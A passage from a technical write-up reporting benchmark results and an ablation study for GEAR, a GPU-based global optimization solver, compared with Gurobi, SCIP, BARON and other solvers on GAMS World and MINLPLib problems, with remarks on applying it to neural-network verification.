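MAiNGO's rule of splitting the longest edge uses only the widths, whereas GEAR's score also accounts for how strongly a variable affects the objective and the constraints that matter for the bound. GEAR considers only variables whose width is at least a fixed fraction of the largest, so that it doesn't keep splitting a narrow variable while leaving wide ones unsplit. It can compute the score without trial splits because it already has all the coefficients.

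### Results on 505 problems

Zhou and colleagues took 265 problems from the GAMS World collection and 240 from MINLPLib, all with continuous variables and finite bounds. They counted a problem as solved if, within 180 seconds, the solver returned a feasible point and a lower bound with a relative gap of at most 0.0001 between the point's objective value and the bound.

| Solver | GAMS World | MINLPLib | Total solved |
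|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 251 | 170 | 421 |
| Gurobi | 227 | 174 | 401 |
| SCIP | 209 | 155 | 364 |
| BARON | 168 | 129 | 297 |
| Xpress | 176 | 120 | 296 |
| Couenne | 182 | 100 | 282 |
| LindoGlobal | 164 | 110 | 274 |

GEAR's lead over Gurobi comes entirely from the GAMS World problems, since Gurobi solved four more than GEAR on MINLPLib. Of the problems that only one of the two solved, GEAR solved 38 and Gurobi 18. The six conventional solvers together solved 427 problems, and adding GEAR raised the total to 443.

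All 16 problems that only GEAR solved contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. GEAR solved 131 of the 147 problems with such terms. Zhou and colleagues explain that standard relaxations are loose when these functions are nested, as they are in a sigmoid or tanh network. GEAR also solved 322 of the 330 problems with at most 20 constraints, but only 99 of the other 175.

GEAR is slow on easy problems because preparing the computation and the GPU takes a few seconds. On problems that both GEAR and a conventional solver could solve, the fastest conventional solver took a median of 0.03 to 0.06 seconds, while GEAR took 4 to 29. In number of problems solved, GEAR overtook BARON, Couenne, Xpress and LindoGlobal after 6 to 9 seconds, SCIP after 15 and Gurobi after 35.

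The conventional solvers did better than GEAR on large problems with a special structure, such as pooling, water networks and circle packing. Cutting planes that combine several constraints are important for these problems. GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables.

GEAR solved 293 of the 421 problems before the first split, including 12 of the 16 that no other solver could handle. The remaining 128 needed a median of 318 boxes, and only five needed 100,000 or more. GEAR's results therefore depend on its preprocessing and relaxations at least as much as on the number of boxes it can bound per second.

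### Why the plain verifier pipeline solved none of them

Zhou and colleagues also started with a typical verifier, which splits input boxes, bounds them by propagation and runs a local search for counterexamples. They then added GEAR's components in stages.

| Version | Returned a feasible point | Returned an optimal point | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verifier pipeline | 95 | 56 | 0 |
| + preprocessing and CPU components | 480 | 396 | 219 |
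| + GPU search for feasible points | 496 | 471 | 269 |
| + bounds and clipping that use the constraints | 498 | 472 | 366 |
| + tighter relaxations | 501 | 478 | 410 |
| + GEAR's branching score | 501 | 478 | 421 |

The first version failed because it was built for a different task, searching for counterexamples. That search looks for points with a low objective value and ignores the other constraints, so the values it finds cannot safely be used to discard boxes. Even on the 95 problems without constraints, where every point in the box is feasible, the pipeline did not keep its best point to compare with later bounds. The search reached the optimal value on 56 of these problems, but the pipeline never proved that the value was optimal.

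This zero is not evidence that verifiers perform poorly on verification queries. A query has a fixed threshold from the start and, in reduced space, no constraints other than the input box, so neither reason for the failure applies.

The later stages mainly improved the proofs. Between the third version and the last, the number of optimal points rose only from 471 to 478, while solved problems rose from 269 to 421. Of these stages, bounds and clipping that use the constraints contributed the most, with 97 additional problems. The largest gain across all versions, 219 problems, came from preprocessing and components that run on the CPU.

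### How much this says about networks

A small sigmoid or tanh network in reduced space has few variables, no constraints beyond the box, and many nested exponentials, like the problems on which GEAR did best. In full space, the same network has an equation for every neuron, which makes it more like the problems with many constraints, of which GEAR solved fewer. The image classifier from the previous section, with 3,194 variables, would be larger than any problem GEAR solved in the benchmark.

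The benchmark consists of general nonlinear programs, so the solvers, including BARON and SCIP, may rank differently on trained networks, where the size of the weights and the choice of exponential formula can change running times by factors of thousands. Zhou and colleagues also did not test MAiNGO or EAGO, the two solvers that have both McCormick relaxations in the inputs and activation envelopes.

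The solvers also had unequal hardware, with GEAR using an NVIDIA RTX 5090 and the others a processor with 8 cores and 16 threads. Zhou and colleagues tuned the settings of each conventional solver on 40 of the problems, but some of these solvers make little use of extra threads on continuous problems. The benchmark therefore compares the programs' performance on one powerful workstation, and does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the GPU.

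MAiNGO solved the peaks, fermentation and compressor problems in under half a second, which is less than GEAR's start-up time alone. A GPU solver could help more on deeper networks, but a fair comparison there would have MAiNGO's subgradient tightening switched on.
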